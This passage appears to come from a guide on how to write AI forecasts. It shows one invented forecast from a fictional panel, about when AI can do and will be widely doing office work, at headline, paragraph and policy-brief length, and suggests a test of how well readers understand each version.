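Real forecasts rarely include all of this. The Forecasting Research Institute's post about LEAP's 2026 survey comes close. Its text defines AGI, gives the survey's dates, and states the 80% chance and the condition attached to the 2050 median. But the heading doesn't make clear that the 2050 date is conditional, so someone who reads only the heading may take it for the experts' overall median.

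### One forecast at three lengths

Suppose the forecast in the example comes from a group called the Northgate Panel. Both the panel and its forecast are invented. A newspaper has room for one line:

> Better-than-even odds that AI can do most office work by 2034, and does half of it by 2053, forecasters say

The headline gives two dates and makes clear that they refer to different events. Both probabilities are just over half (56% and 54%). It has no room for the ranges, the 20% chance of "never" or the conditions, so they should come in the first paragraph:

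> In December 2026 the Northgate Panel, a group of 20 forecasters, gave a 56% chance that by 2034 AI will be able to do 90% of the tasks in American office jobs as well and as cheaply as trained staff. It could happen as early as 2028 (a 24% chance) or as late as 2045, and there is a 20% chance that it will not happen this century. Employers would need more time to hand over the work. The panel gives a 26% chance that AI will be doing half of this work by 2040, 46% by 2050 and 73% by 2060. These figures apply only if governments do not stop AI development.

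Officials need more, because they have to decide what to prepare for and when to change their plans:

> In December 2026 the Northgate Panel, 20 forecasters with no financial ties to AI companies, estimated two dates. AI will be *ready* when it can do 90% of the tasks in American office jobs as well as trained staff and at no greater cost, including the cost of checking its work. It will be in *wide use* when it completes half of all American office work with no person involved. The panel put the chance that AI is ready at 24% by the end of 2028, 56% by the end of 2034 and 80% by the end of 2045, with no further rise by 2070 and a 20% chance that it will not be ready this century. It put the chance of wide use at 0% by the end of 2028, 7% by 2034, 39% by 2045, 73% by 2060 and 80% by 2070. The forecast assumes that major powers do not go to war with each other and that governments neither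 stop the development of AI nor ban its use in offices. The panel treated the time firms need to adopt AI as independent of when it is ready. If AI that arrives early also spreads fast, the chance of wide use by 2034 rises from 7% to 24%. If AI that arrives early spreads slowly, that chance falls to zero, and wide use would come between 2044 and 2053, if at all. Plans for retraining and payroll taxes should work in either case. The panel would expect AI to be ready sooner if systems began to complete software projects of several weeks without help. It would expect wide use sooner if insurers and banks let AI finish a fast-growing share of claims and invoices alone, or if new customers needed much less help to install it. Security measures should depend mainly on when AI is ready, and retraining mainly on how much of the work it is doing. The panel will publish its next forecast in June 2027.

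A real panel would spread its probabilities over every year instead of three, and would probably round them to the nearest 5%, since nobody can tell a 54% chance from a 56% one. The exact figures here let readers check the arithmetic.

Researchers could easily test the three versions by showing each one to a different group and asking how much office work the panel expects AI to be doing in 2034. A fourth group could see a headline with only the earlier date. If many people in that group answered "most of it" and few in the other groups did, that would be good evidence that the second date is worth the extra words.
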